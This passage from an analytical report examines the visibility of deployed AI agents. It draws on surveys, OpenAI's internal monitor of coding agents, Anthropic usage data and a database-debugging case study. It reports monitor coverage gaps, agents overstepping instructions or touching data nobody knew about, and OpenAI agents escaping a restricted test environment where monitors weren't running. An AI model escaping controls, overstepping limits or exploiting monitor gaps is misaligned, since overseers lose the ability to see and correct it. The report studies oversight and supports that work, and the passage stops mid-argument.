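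Expected answers also become outdated, so an agent that follows the new refund policy can fail a test case written under the old one. Mirza recommends checking the steps of a run as well as its answer, and gives the hypothetical example of a network-planning agent that starts skipping the analysis of whether two cable routes are truly separate after a model update. Checking the steps would catch that, but the list of required steps is also an assumption that someone has to maintain. Old test cases also leave out the kinds of request that customers have only just begun to make.

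Chen and colleagues suggest a way to correct for human reviewers becoming harsher over time. They estimated the change from votes on other unchanged models, and correcting for it reduced the average monthly rise in double rejections from 1.40 percentage points to 0.19. The shop could mix some of last year's emails into each month's review. If reviewers now rate those emails lower than they did last year, their standards have probably changed.

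### Source checks and written assumptions

The document check that Vu's team adopted takes little effort, but it works only if it fetches the original. If it reads from the same cache as the agent, the two copies will always match. The check also misses decisions that never reach the document, as when a manager tells colleagues in a chat that the new refund window starts next week.

A written list can include conditions that no document contains. Each needs an owner who will hear about a change, and preferably an automatic check:

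| Assumption | Owner | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's refund window matches the published one | Head of customer service | Compare the agent's copy with the policy page before each run |
| "units_sellable" leaves out items already sold | Warehouse manager | Query a test product with known stock every night |
| The model is the version the shop tested | Engineer on duty | Read the model name in each response, and replay fixed cases |
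| Customers ask this agent only for refunds | Support manager | Read a sample of requests each month |

The list goes out of date if an owner leaves and nobody takes over. It also leaves out assumptions that everyone takes for granted. Before subscriptions went on sale, nobody at the shop would have thought to write down that a refund settles a customer's complaint.

Few monitoring methods have evidence from live use. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources that presented an approach or tool for monitoring machine-learning systems. Only nine evaluated monitoring in live production, and 45 offered no formal evaluation. An operator can at least test its own checks, for instance by changing the refund window in a test copy of the policy and seeing whether the head of customer service gets an alert.

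## What practitioners report as their main blind spots

Most evidence on how well companies can see what their agents do comes from asking the people who build and run them. A blind spot is a kind of agent behaviour that operators say they cannot see, or that others show them they cannot see. Surveys capture only the blind spots that operators know about. For example, the shop owner who accepted the reporting agent's "quiet day" would have told a pollster that refund monitoring was working well.

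### Twenty interviews and 86 deployed systems

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses between April and November 2025. Most of the researchers work at universities, including Berkeley and Stanford, and the rest at IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. The main results are based on the 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot.

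The three best-known figures rest on far fewer answers than 306:

| Result | Who answered | Range with a random sample of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 74% check the agent's work with people | 31 survey respondents | 57% to 86% |
| 68% of agents take ten steps or fewer before a person intervenes | 60 survey respondents | 56% to 79% |
| 75% of teams have no benchmark set | 20 interviewed teams | 53% to 89% |

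Only 31 people described how they evaluate their agents, partly because every question was optional and some depended on earlier answers. According to the abstract, 74% "depend primarily" on human evaluation, but people could tick several methods, so 74% is the share who use it at all. Among the same 31 people, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules.

In the interviews, human checking often meant that the agent suggested an action and an expert approved it. At one company, engineers carry out the fixes an agent recommends for failing services. Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge also kept people involved. The judge scores its confidence in each response, and experts read the responses with low scores plus a random sample of those with high scores. The random sample matters because a judge can give a wrong answer a high confidence score.

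Pan and colleagues use "benchmark set" to mean a collection of tasks with expected outputs. The 15 teams without one relied on user feedback, monitoring of live use, and A/B tests, which compare two versions on different groups of users. Some teams in regulated fields needed months to collect and label cases. Others customised the agent for each client, so no single set would fit. Some mistakes also take a long time to appear. One agent helps clinicians prepare requests for insurance approval, and its team learns of a mistake only from a financial loss or a delayed approval.

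The teams limit the steps deliberately. Sixteen of the 20 teams gave their agents a structured workflow, and one team's agent can write bug reports for engineers but cannot change the live system. These teams keep an agent's behaviour visible mainly by limiting what it can do. The shop could do the same by letting the refund agent propose refunds but not pay them, though an employee would have to handle each one.

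These results probably describe unusually careful teams, because the researchers set out to study successful deployments and began with companies in their own professional network. Many of the interviewed teams used models from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, so the step limits may have loosened since. Amazon, Google, IBM and other companies that sell AI services helped fund the work, but the study doesn't promote a product.

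### The vendor surveys

Most other figures come from companies that sell software for building, monitoring or securing agents. Many of their questions are about observability, which roughly means being able to tell from a system's records what it is doing and why.

Monte Carlo's *Agents in Production* (2026) has the most direct questions about blind spots, and it reports the answers of "builders" (engineers, developers and technical leads) separately from those of engineering leaders. Cisco's *Splunk State of Observability 2026* (2026) has the largest sample of the surveys with a published method. Cisco owns the monitoring company Splunk, and the research firm Oxford Economics carried out the survey. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* (2026) draws on a survey open to anyone, whereas Dynatrace's *The pulse of agentic AI* (2026) covers only senior leaders at large companies. Cleanlab's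 *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025) has the smallest sample, because Cleanlab kept only people whose agents were already serving real users. Under30CEO summarises a 2026 survey by New Relic, another monitoring company. Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing the connections between programs, asked technology executives how many of their agents nobody was watching.

| Sponsor | Date of survey | Sample | Question, paraphrased | Result |
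|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | April–November 2025 | 86 deployed systems, 31 answers here | How do you evaluate the agent? | 74% use people |
| Cleanlab | August 2025 | 95 people with live agents | Are you satisfied with your observability tools? | Fewer than a third are |
| LangChain | November–December 2025 | 1,340 people, 49% from firms with under 100 staff | Do you have observability? Do you run evaluations? | 89% have some form of it; 52% evaluate on test sets and 37% on live runs |
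| Gravitee | December 2025 | 750 executives in the US and UK | What share of your agents is unmonitored? | 47% or 53%, depending on the account |
| Monte Carlo | Early 2026 | 165 builders and 95 leaders, at firms with 1,000 or more staff | Where are your blind spots? Can you easily trace a failure? | 62% of builders name agent behaviour; 47% can trace a failure end to end |
| Cisco, for Splunk | February–March 2026 | 2,050 IT and engineering staff in ten countries | Can you measure things such as response quality? | 56% cannot |
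| New Relic, in Under30CEO | Published 2026 | 2,575 people | Do you monitor agentic systems? | 44% do |
| Dynatrace | Published 2026 | 919 senior leaders, at firms with revenue of $100 million or more | What share of agents' decisions does a person verify? | 69% |

The percentages in the last column are shares of different things, so averaging or ranking them would not be meaningful. Gravitee's is a share of agents, Dynatrace's is a share of decisions, and most of the others are shares of respondents.

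### Blind spots that recur

A fairer ranking counts how many of the surveys turned up the same problem:

1. Whether the result was right (five surveys). Besides the 56% in Cisco's Splunk survey, LangChain found that only 44.8% of respondents with live agents evaluate real runs and that 22.8% do no evaluation at all. Fifteen of Pan and colleagues' 20 teams had no benchmark set. Most of Cleanlab's respondents were dissatisfied or neutral about their tools for observability and evaluation, and 52% of Monte Carlo's builders learned of problems from customers.
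2. What the agent did on the way to the result (three surveys). This covers Monte Carlo's figures on agent behaviour and tracing. In LangChain's survey, 28.5% of respondents with live agents couldn't inspect individual steps and tool calls. Dynatrace found that 41% saw limited visibility into agents' decisions as a barrier to production.
3. Who should be watching (two surveys). According to Infosecurity Magazine, 38% of the Splunk respondents said their organisation had no clear owner for monitoring AI. In Dynatrace's survey, 40% had trouble coordinating investigations across tools or teams.
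4. What else the agent touched (two surveys). Among Monte Carlo's builders who had deployed agents faster than their teams were ready for, 63% had found an agent using data or systems they didn't know about. Dynatrace found that 36% struggled to trace the effects of unintended behaviour on other systems.

Dynatrace's three percentages may overstate how common these problems are. They break down a broader barrier, "technical challenges in managing and monitoring agents at scale", which 51% of respondents named. If only those respondents saw the detailed list, 41% of them would be about 21% of the whole sample.

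Correctness has the strongest case for being the main blind spot because vendors and academics both found it in very different samples. It is also the hardest one to fix by buying a tracing tool. The shop could record all six steps of the kettle refund and still have no check that compares the order with the customer's complaint.

Monte Carlo's 62% is harder to interpret because "agent behaviour" is a broad category that includes how agents use tools, where the sequence of steps breaks down, and what happens when agents deal with each other. An engineer who can't see which order the refund agent chose would tick the same box as one who can't follow a claim from the refund agent to the fraud agent, even though they need different fixes. A broad category also attracts more ticks than a narrow one.

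Cleanlab's respondents seemed much less worried about tools. Only 5% named accurate tool calling as a top technical challenge, which Cleanlab took as a sign that most production agents were still simple. It's also possible that tool calls were working well, or that teams lacked the records they needed to notice the calls that went wrong. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

The 52% figure is the share of builders who said they hear about problems from customers, not the share of problems that customers find. Monte Carlo's head of content in effect makes a stronger claim than the release does.

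Complaints are also skewed, because customers seldom report mistakes in their favour, such as the kettle refund. A team that relies on complaints will mostly hear about mistakes that cost customers money.

When ownership is unclear, several teams can see a problem without recognising what it is. Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* gives the example of an agent stuck in a loop that calls an internal service thousands of times a minute. Engineers see a performance fault, while the security team sees what looks like an attack. Some respondents know who the owner is but can't see the records themselves. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 42% said their main challenge in observing AI was that another team was responsible for it.

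Some blind spots may result from limited budgets. In Cisco's Splunk survey, 57% of respondents said that collecting and storing monitoring data cost more than the infrastructure being monitored. Those companies have a good reason to record less, even if their engineers want more data.

Outdated assumptions are missing from the ranking, probably because hardly anyone asked about them. Dynatrace came closest to asking, and found that 41% monitored live outputs for drift or anomalies and 40% had difficulty monitoring performance, cost or compliance as new agents or versions arrived. In Pan and colleagues' interviews, one team kept old models running beside new ones because upgrades could break its agents. Cleanlab found that 70% of regulated companies rebuilt the software around their agents at least every three months, so a test could be out of date within three months of being written.

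### Why leaders report more confidence than builders

Monte Carlo describes leaders as "significantly more likely" than builders to report that their company treats agents like other production software. The differences are smaller than this suggests:

| Practice | Leaders | Builders | Chance of a gap at least this large if the groups really agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews after incidents | 69% | 62% | 26% |
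| Defined service targets | 62% | 54% | 21% |
| Automatic rollback or a kill switch | 62% | 52% | 12% |
| Agreed criteria for when an agent is ready | 58% | 46% | 6% |

The last column assumes that all 95 leaders and 165 builders answered. None of the four differences is statistically significant by the usual standard, which requires this chance to be below 5%. With groups of this size, a gap would have to be about 13 percentage points to qualify. All four gaps point the same way, which is some evidence of a real difference, but the same people answered all four questions, so these aren't four independent tests.

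Even if the difference is real, leaders could be right. If six of a company's ten teams running agents have a kill switch, a vice-president asked whether the company has kill switches might say yes, while builders on the other four teams say no. Leaders and builders may also work at different companies, since Monte Carlo doesn't mention pairing them when it describes its method.

Leaders are also more likely to know what the policy is than how closely people follow it. According to Shadow AI Watch, an unsigned website that summarises Gravitee's full report, 82% of executives were confident that their policies protected them against misuse of agents. Only 14.4% of agents had gone live with full approval from security and IT. Both figures can be true if the policies are sound but most teams don't follow them.

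Incentives may widen the gap between leaders' and builders' answers, since neither group is neutral. Leaders who admit to poor oversight are criticising their own departments, while builders who report poor tools may hope to get better ones.

Monte Carlo's most striking contrast compares authority over agents with visibility into them. It presents senior leaders as the most confident in their visibility because 82% said they had clear authority to intervene, then notes that 50% had discovered an agent using data or systems they didn't know about. But someone can have the authority to switch off an agent without being able to see what it does. The shop's owner, for example, can shut down the refund agent at any time without knowing that it refunded the wrong kettle.

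Sekuj suggests that shared accountability helps. Where engineering alone answered for agents' failures, 70% of builders expected to rebuild much of what they had shipped and 63% had discovered unauthorised access. Where engineering and leadership shared accountability, the figures were 22% and 39%. However, Sekuj gives the same 70% and 63% for builders who deployed before their teams were ready. The two groups may overlap heavily, or one of the labels may be wrong. Companies that shared accountability also deployed more slowly, which could explain their better results.

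Researchers could test this better by asking a leader and a builder at the same company about the same agent, then checking their answers. For example, both could estimate how long it would take to find every order the agent changed yesterday, and an engineer could then time the search. With the present design of separate groups, researchers would need about 600 leaders and 600 builders for an 80% chance of detecting an eight-point gap.

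### What the figures can support

Every vendor in the table sells something that addresses the problem it asked about, and sponsors of the Cloud Security Alliance's surveys helped write the questions. In both cases, the sponsor's influence shows more in the choice of questions than in the answers, and it doesn't mean that anyone invented answers. When Pan and colleagues asked practitioners for their top priority in developing agents, 38% chose technical performance, which includes reliability, and only 3% chose governance. A survey limited to governance would give a very different impression of what worries them.

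DataRobot's *The Unmet AI Needs Survey 2026* (2026) reports that 94% of organisations had operating issues after deploying agents. Such a high figure is unsurprising, because the question was vague and almost any software has operating issues.

Survey results depend heavily on who responds. In August 2025, 95 of the 1,837 people who responded to Cleanlab, or about 5%, had agents in production. Three months later, 57% of LangChain's respondents had agents in production. Adoption can't have grown elevenfold in that time. Cleanlab screened out pilots, while LangChain, whose tools many agent builders use, ran a public survey in which 63% of respondents worked in technology. Cleanlab's sample of 95 is also small enough for one person to change a reported percentage. Its report gives both 63% and 62% for companies planning to improve observability, which is the difference between 60 respondents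 and 59.

Some surveys reach software buyers more than the people who operate agents. New Relic (2026) surveyed 200 people about AI in software engineering, all of them managers or above with authority to purchase software. They can report what their company bought, but may never have had to piece together what an agent did in a failed run.

"Observability" is the least reliable word in these surveys because each respondent decides what counts. In LangChain's survey, the figures for people with live agents fall as the question becomes more specific:

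| What the respondent has | Share |
|---|---|
| Some form of observability | 94% |
| Tracing of individual steps and tool calls | 71.5% |
| Evaluation of live runs | 44.8% |

If the shop counted only completed runs and errors, it could truthfully put itself in the 94%, but it could not see the $129 refund. The last two rows imply that at least 27% of these respondents can inspect each step but don't evaluate live runs.

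The share of companies with no monitoring varies just as widely. Only 1% of the leaders Dynatrace surveyed said they did not monitor communication between agents. In New Relic's survey, according to Under30CEO, 22% of financial firms ran agents with no monitoring, while 38% monitored agentic systems. The other 62% were not all running unmonitored agents. If the 38% and the 22% are separate groups, the remaining 40% may have no agents, in which case about 37% of firms with agents (22 out of 60) leave them unmonitored.

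Answers within one survey can also conflict. Dynatrace reports that people verify 69% of agents' decisions, but only 47% of its respondents listed human review of outputs among their validation methods. Both figures could be right if the companies that review by hand also have the agents that make most of the decisions, though it seems more likely that leaders were guessing at the 69%. In Cisco's Splunk survey, 56% of respondents couldn't measure things such as response quality, yet 58% said they were effective at spotting hallucinations (made-up answers). If everyone answered both questions, at least 14% gave both answers.

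The surveys are good evidence that checking agents' work lags behind recording it, because that pattern appears within a single sample and doesn't depend on comparing surveys from different sponsors. The exact percentages of companies they report are unreliable.

### Gravitee's 47%

The main figure from Gravitee's survey has appeared with opposite meanings. The polling firm Opinion Matters questioned 750 technology executives, 500 in the US and 250 in the UK, at companies with at least 250 employees. Gravitee announced in February 2026 that 47% of agents were "not actively monitored and not secured". IT Brief UK's *Half of corporate AI agents running without oversight* (2026) repeated the 47%, but CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026) put the average share of such agents at 53%.

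A month later, Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026) broke down the unmonitored share by industry. Gravitee's full report states that only 47.1% of agents are monitored or secured, according to *52% of your enterprise AI agents are running without a security log*, a post by t49qnsx7qt-kpanks on a site for developers.

| Account | Figure | What it describes |
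|---|---|---|
| Gravitee, February release | 47% | Agents without monitoring |
| CSO Online | 53% | Agents without monitoring |
| Gravitee, March release | 42% to 50%, by industry | Agents without monitoring |
| Full report, as quoted by t49qnsx7qt-kpanks | 47.1% | Agents with monitoring |

Since 47 and 53 add up to 100, somebody has probably swapped the two groups. The industry figures help to narrow this down. Shadow AI Watch lists the share of respondents from each industry, and weighting the March figures by those shares gives

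(23.6 × 49.03 + 20.8 × 47.21 + 17.7 × 50.10 + 17.4 × 42.41 + 16.3 × 45.98) / 95.8 ≈ 47.1.

The terms are telecommunications, financial services, manufacturing, healthcare and transport, in that order. So the March release apparently uses the same data as the full report but labels the agents unmonitored where the report labels them monitored. No weighted average of these five figures could reach CSO Online's 53%, because the highest is 50.1%. Either CSO Online is wrong, or both of Gravitee's releases have the labels reversed.

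The mistake would matter most for the comparison between industries. In the March release, manufacturing has the most unmonitored agents and healthcare the fewest. If the labels were reversed, manufacturing would be the best monitored and healthcare the worst. Healthcare also reported the most security incidents, which would fit the reversed labels if monitoring prevents incidents, or the original labels if monitoring helps companies notice them. CSO Online's article includes details of the calculation that the release leaves out, so its writer may have seen the underlying results, which makes 53% slightly more credible. Confirming which version is right would require the original question and answers.

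The accounts of Gravitee's survey also use two kinds of phrase that mean different things. One describes agents that are "not monitored and not secured", and the other describes agents that are not "monitored and secured", which includes those with just one of the two. If 40 out of 100 agents are both monitored and secured, 20 are only monitored, 10 are only secured and 30 are neither, the first phrase covers 30% of agents and the second covers 60%.

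Gravitee's "3 million agents" is an extrapolation. CSO Online explains that it starts from government estimates of 77,000 US and 8,250 UK businesses with at least 250 employees, and multiplies the total by the average number of agents that respondents reported:

85,250 × 36.9 ≈ 3.15 million.

Taking 47% of this gives the 1.5 million agents "at risk of going rogue", while 53% would give about 1.7 million. The calculation assumes that companies outside the survey have as many agents as those in it, although a company with no agents has less reason to answer the survey. An average can also hide an uneven spread. If nine companies have 10 agents each and the tenth has 279, the average is 36.9, but the typical company has 10.

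The size of the sample is uncertain too. OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can’t stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds* describes the full report as a survey of 919 executives and practitioners, the same size as Dynatrace's sample. This could be a coincidence or a mix-up. Shadow AI Watch treats the samples of 919 and 750 as separate surveys and gives an industry breakdown for the 919, which makes a mix-up less likely. But the finding that 88% of organisations had confirmed or suspected security incidents appears in accounts of both samples, so it is unclear which one it came from.

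Gravitee later used the figure in its launch announcement for a product that controls agents' connections to models and tools, repeating that nearly half of agents ran without active monitoring or security.

Even with the labels clarified, many of the executives were estimating a share of a total they didn't know. An agent that a marketing employee built and forgot is missing from both the monitored and the unmonitored count. The shop could get a firmer total by checking which credentials are in use, as it might do for its registry, and then find out how many of those agents anyone reviews.

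## What direct measurement of deployed agents shows

Records of real runs don't depend on an executive's guess about how many agents a company has or how closely anyone watches them, but they contain only what somebody chose to collect. Most of the large collections published in 2026 come from companies that make models or sell monitoring, and the data are mainly counts of minutes, errors and alerts. One small study of a single engineering team follows an agent's decisions closely enough to identify the wrong ones.

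### OpenAI's review of its own coding agents

OpenAI uses a second model to monitor the coding agents it runs internally. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes the system as of March. The second model reviews each session's whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls, within 30 minutes of the session's end. It checks for conduct that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's security and compliance rules, and passes suspicious cases to people.

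The system covered tens of millions of runs in five months. It did not cover less than 0.1% of traffic, mainly in custom or local setups. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them deliberate tests by OpenAI's staff. No real conversation reached the highest severity.

If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, there was at most one moderate alert for every 20,000 runs. The monitor looks for agents that overstep their instructions, so this rate leaves out other errors, such as a coding agent that followed the rules but wrote a faulty program, or an honest mix-up like the kettle refund. The uncovered 0.1% of 20 million runs would be up to 20,000 runs. At the same alert rate they would include one moderate case, but unusual setups may well have a different rate.

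Later coverage figures describe other kinds of traffic:

| Period | Share | Traffic it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Five months to March 2026 | Over 99.9% covered | Internal coding agents |
| On or before 21 July 2026 | About 75% to 94% eligible for monitoring | Internal agents using models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5 |
| End of October 2026 | All covered | Internal use of Codex, plus reinforcement-learning runs and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra |

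The July estimate comes from outside researchers at METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports the range, and The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* gives the date it applies to. The October figures are OpenAI's own, reported in The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. The rows refer to different traffic, so they don't show that coverage fell and then recovered.

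In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a restricted test environment. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, the company acknowledged that the incident began in internal security evaluations where its behaviour monitors weren't running. A coverage figure for everyday coding work couldn't have revealed that gap, because it doesn't include evaluation traffic.

If the uncovered share of runs stays the same while use grows, the number of unseen runs still grows. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of their own.

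### When the monitor catches everything employees report

IT Brief UK adds that the monitor flagged every interaction employees had separately reported, as well as cases nobody had reported. This suggests that the monitor misses almost nothing, but only if the assumptions behind capture-recapture hold. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches.

Let F be the number of bad runs the monitor flagged, R the number employees reported, and B the number found both ways. The estimated total is

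N = F × R / B.

The employees' reports serve as a sample of all the bad runs. The monitor flagged B/R of that sample, so if it also flagged B/R of all bad runs, dividing F by B/R gives the total. With 200 flagged, 20 reported and 10 found both ways, the estimate is 200 × 20 / 10 = 400 bad runs. The two methods together found 210, which leaves an estimated 190 that neither found.

In OpenAI's case every reported run was also flagged, so B equals R and the formula reduces to N = F. Taken literally, the monitor missed nothing. But the formula assumes that employees are just as likely to report a bad run the monitor would miss as one it would flag. This fails if both notice the same conspicuous cases, as in this invented example:

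| | Conspicuous | Subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 100 | 30 | 130 |
| Reported by employees | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Found both ways | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The estimate is 130 × 20 / 20 = 130, when the true total is 400. The monitor has missed 270 bad runs, yet it has flagged everything that employees reported. (The error can also go the other way. If employees mostly reported what the monitor overlooked, the overlap would be small and the estimate too high.)

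The number of reports also matters, and IT Brief UK doesn't give it. If employees reported ten cases and the monitor flagged all ten, its true catch rate for cases of that kind could be as low as 74%, at the 95% confidence level. With 100 reports, all flagged, the lower limit would be 97%. The 1,000 alerts can't be used directly as F, because many came from tests and some may have been false alarms.

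OpenAI said it couldn't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real traffic. Checking a random sample of unflagged runs would help, because a subtle case is as likely to be in the sample as a conspicuous one. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes such a check in the system OpenAI announced in October. Lightweight detectors screen the activity first, and a model then reviews a random 5% of what they don't flag more fully. If that review found three bad runs, the estimate for all the unflagged traffic would be about 60 (3 / 0.05).

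This estimate would still leave out anything the reviewing model fails to recognise. Internal Codex traffic skips the detectors and goes straight to the reviewing model, so the 5% sample doesn't measure what OpenAI misses in its own coding work.

### How long agents work unattended

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on Claude Code sessions, which the company can follow in full, and on a random sample of 998,481 API tool calls from agents built by thousands of customers. Claude classified the calls because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading them.

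In Claude Code, a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled, so a different mix of users may explain part of the change.

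*AI Agent Autonomy*, a later analysis by jellyfishresearch, uses Claude Code records from customers of Jellyfish, which sells productivity data to software companies. The median session lasted one minute and the 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes. The median is not very informative, because the duration formula adds a minute to every result, so one minute is the lowest possible value.

Session length is a poor measure of how much an agent did while nobody was watching, because long sessions may contain little work. jellyfishresearch found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined 24 hours of records from three deployed agents, including 141,376 sessions with a search agent, and found that sessions were idle for far longer than they were executing.

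### How experienced users supervise agents

People who have used Claude Code more often let it act without approving each step, but they also interrupt it more:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but users interrupt only when they notice something, so interruptions don't show how often users should have stepped in and didn't. Some interruptions also have nothing to do with mistakes. In 17% of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

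Experience may not have caused the difference. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session, leaving those who trusted it more from the start. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

Jellyfish's figures seem more worrying, partly because of its definitions. People were active for at most 30% of the time in 9% of the shorter turns and 83% of the longest ones. A turn ends when the person steps in, so an hour-long turn is almost bound to contain little human activity. Someone who reads along without typing would apparently count as uninvolved.

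In the API sample, about 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. The figure was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. These estimates could be too high or too low. Anthropic checked Claude's classifications and found that Claude had sometimes identified a person where there was none. But a customer's employees may also review an agent's work later, in a system that Anthropic can't observe.

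Only 0.8% of the tool calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. The share of requests that include an irreversible action is probably much higher. In *TraceLab* (2026), a collection of records from Claude and Codex, coding agents averaged about 11 tool calls per request. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about 8% of requests of that length would include at least one (1 − 0.992¹¹). In practice, the share varies by agent, from zero for one that only reads files to 100% for a refund agent that emails the customer at the end of each run.

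### What telemetry leaves out

Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, released in April 2026 according to Scoop's *As Companies Race To Scale, AI Is Straining Under Operational Limits* (2026), uses records from more than a thousand customers of the monitoring company. Its error figures cover calls to language models, whether or not an agent made them:

| | February 2026 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
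| Model calls that returned an error | 5% | 2% |
| Share of those errors caused by rate limits | 60% | Almost a third |
| Calls that failed for other reasons (calculated) | 2% | About 1.4% |

Most of the improvement between the two months came from fewer rate-limit errors, which occur when a customer sends more requests in a given period than the provider allows. Scoop's article carrying Datadog's announcement includes only the 5% figure, but the report also includes the lower figure for March.

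Datadog's sample is large, since the 8.4 million rate-limit errors in March imply roughly 1.3 billion model calls. But Datadog counts a call as failed only if it returned an error, so every model call in the kettle refund would be among the 98% that did not.

Datasets that researchers can share often leave out the material needed to judge an agent's work. *TraceLab* removed the text of user messages, tool inputs and tool outputs to protect privacy, and kept only its length in characters. Researchers can therefore count the tools an agent used, but cannot tell whether it used them correctly.

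One person's work can also be hard to follow across several products. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026) points out that OpenTelemetry's spans for AI systems and the traces in Langfuse, a monitoring product, don't carry a session identity from one tool to another by default. If a developer starts a change in Claude Code and finishes it in Cursor, another coding tool, the records show two unrelated sessions unless someone has linked them.

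### Eight database incidents

*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) follows Claude Code as a team used it to repair a live system that sends marketing messages. Pinto worked at the company and directed the agent. The study covers 27 sessions with about 3,000 tool calls and concentrates on eight database incidents within ten days. The sessions total about 410 hours, but they stayed open across working days, so the agent averaged only about seven tool calls an hour.

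Pinto compared the agent's transcripts with the history of changes to the code. An explanation or fix counted as a false start if the agent later withdrew it or a later change corrected it. The five incidents that depended on several processes running at once all began with a false start. In one, the agent rejected six explanations for slow sending before it found the cause, a limit on how many retries the system handled at a time.

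In all five, the agent lacked evidence from the live system, and in four it also made a reasoning error. During a deadlock, in which two database transactions each wait for the other, the application's log cut off the error message before the part that identified the other process. The database server's log had the full message, but the agent couldn't open that log. Truncated records can therefore mislead the agent as well as the people supervising it.

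Pinto credits the discovery of the false starts to a person who knew enough about databases to question the agent and check whether each fix held. The team was also already investigating every incident, and the system usually kept failing when a fix was wrong, an advantage that most reviewers of agents' work don't have. If a wrong fix had happened to stop the symptoms, both the transcript and the code history would have recorded a success.

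The team's records also understate how much the agent did, because it saved its code changes under the engineer's identity. Of 1,019 changes over four months, 293 were labelled as having an AI co-author, but only two of the five developers used the label.

The study covers one team, and Pinto alone classified the incidents. An open-weights model from DeepSeek handled about 79% of the model calls and Claude Opus about 17%, so a different mix of models might have made fewer reasoning errors. The results show how an agent can make mistakes when it lacks evidence, but not how often this happens elsewhere.

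### Who can see what

The kettle refund shows how the evidence is divided when a shop builds an agent on another company's model:

| Party | What it can see | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The complaint, both orders and the agent's request to refund $129 | Whether the money moved, and whether an employee checked the refund later |
| Payment company, whose tool the agent calls | A valid $129 refund | The complaint and the shop's policy |
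| Monitoring vendor | Timings and errors, plus messages if the shop sends them | Which kettle was cracked, unless the messages include it |
| Shop, as operator | All of its own records, including what comes back to the warehouse | The model's internal workings, and anything it didn't record |
| Customer | The email, the $129 and the cracked kettle | The other steps, and whether an agent or a person took them |

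The provider's view is more fragmented than the table suggests. Anthropic can't reliably link separate API requests into one session. It also can't tell whether a financial trade that Claude orders takes place, or whether a request comes from a live product or a test.

OpenAI can read so much of its internal agents' work because it both provides the models and runs the agents. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI also monitors some outside deployments of its most capable models, but doesn't routinely send flagged cases from them to its own human reviewers. Business customers can set up alerts for their own security teams, but those that don't can't count on OpenAI to tell them about a suspicious run.

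Only the shop could combine the complaint, the payment and the returned kettle, so it has the best chance of finding the mistake. But it has far fewer engineers than the companies that publish monitoring figures.

### The missing measurement

None of these sources measures the share of consequential agent actions that operators miss. An action is consequential if, for example, it moves money, changes a live record or reaches a customer. Calculating the share requires a complete list of such actions and a way to find out what the operator knew about each. Alerts cover only what a monitor detected, Wu's incidents include only what came to light, and surveys record only what operators believe.

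AI companies have begun to publish related figures about themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents working alone succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. These success rates don't show how many of the failures the researchers would have noticed unaided.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how well people oversee agents' actions on the company's own systems. Mediafax's *Claude, asistentul AI creat de Anthropic, își va dezvolta următorul model* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there in August, and that the oversight measures concern how often monitoring detects misconduct. Such a detection rate would be close to the missing figure for one unusually well-equipped operator, but only if the company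 had an independent way to find the misconduct its monitoring missed.

The shop could estimate what share of wrong refunds it misses by drawing 500 refunds at random from the payment company's list and comparing each with the complaint and the returned item. If 20 were wrong and the shop already knew about 12 of them, it would have missed 8 out of 20, or 40%. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from 19% to 64%.

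The shop would need to find around 92 wrong refunds to narrow this to about ten percentage points either way. If 4% of refunds are wrong, as in this sample, it would have to check about 2,300 refunds. If only one in 500 is wrong, it would have to check 46,000, which would take one employee more than a year at three minutes each.

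## Does invisible behaviour accumulate? The argument and its objections

Even an exact figure for the share of wrong refunds that the shop misses would describe a single moment. It wouldn't show whether the number of undiscovered faults is rising. The argument that unseen behaviour accumulates has five premises:

1. An agent chooses many of its actions during a run, so nobody can fix them at design time.
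2. Teams design records and checks around the actions they expect.
3. Companies keep adding agents, permissions and unattended steps.
4. The capacity to review this work grows more slowly.
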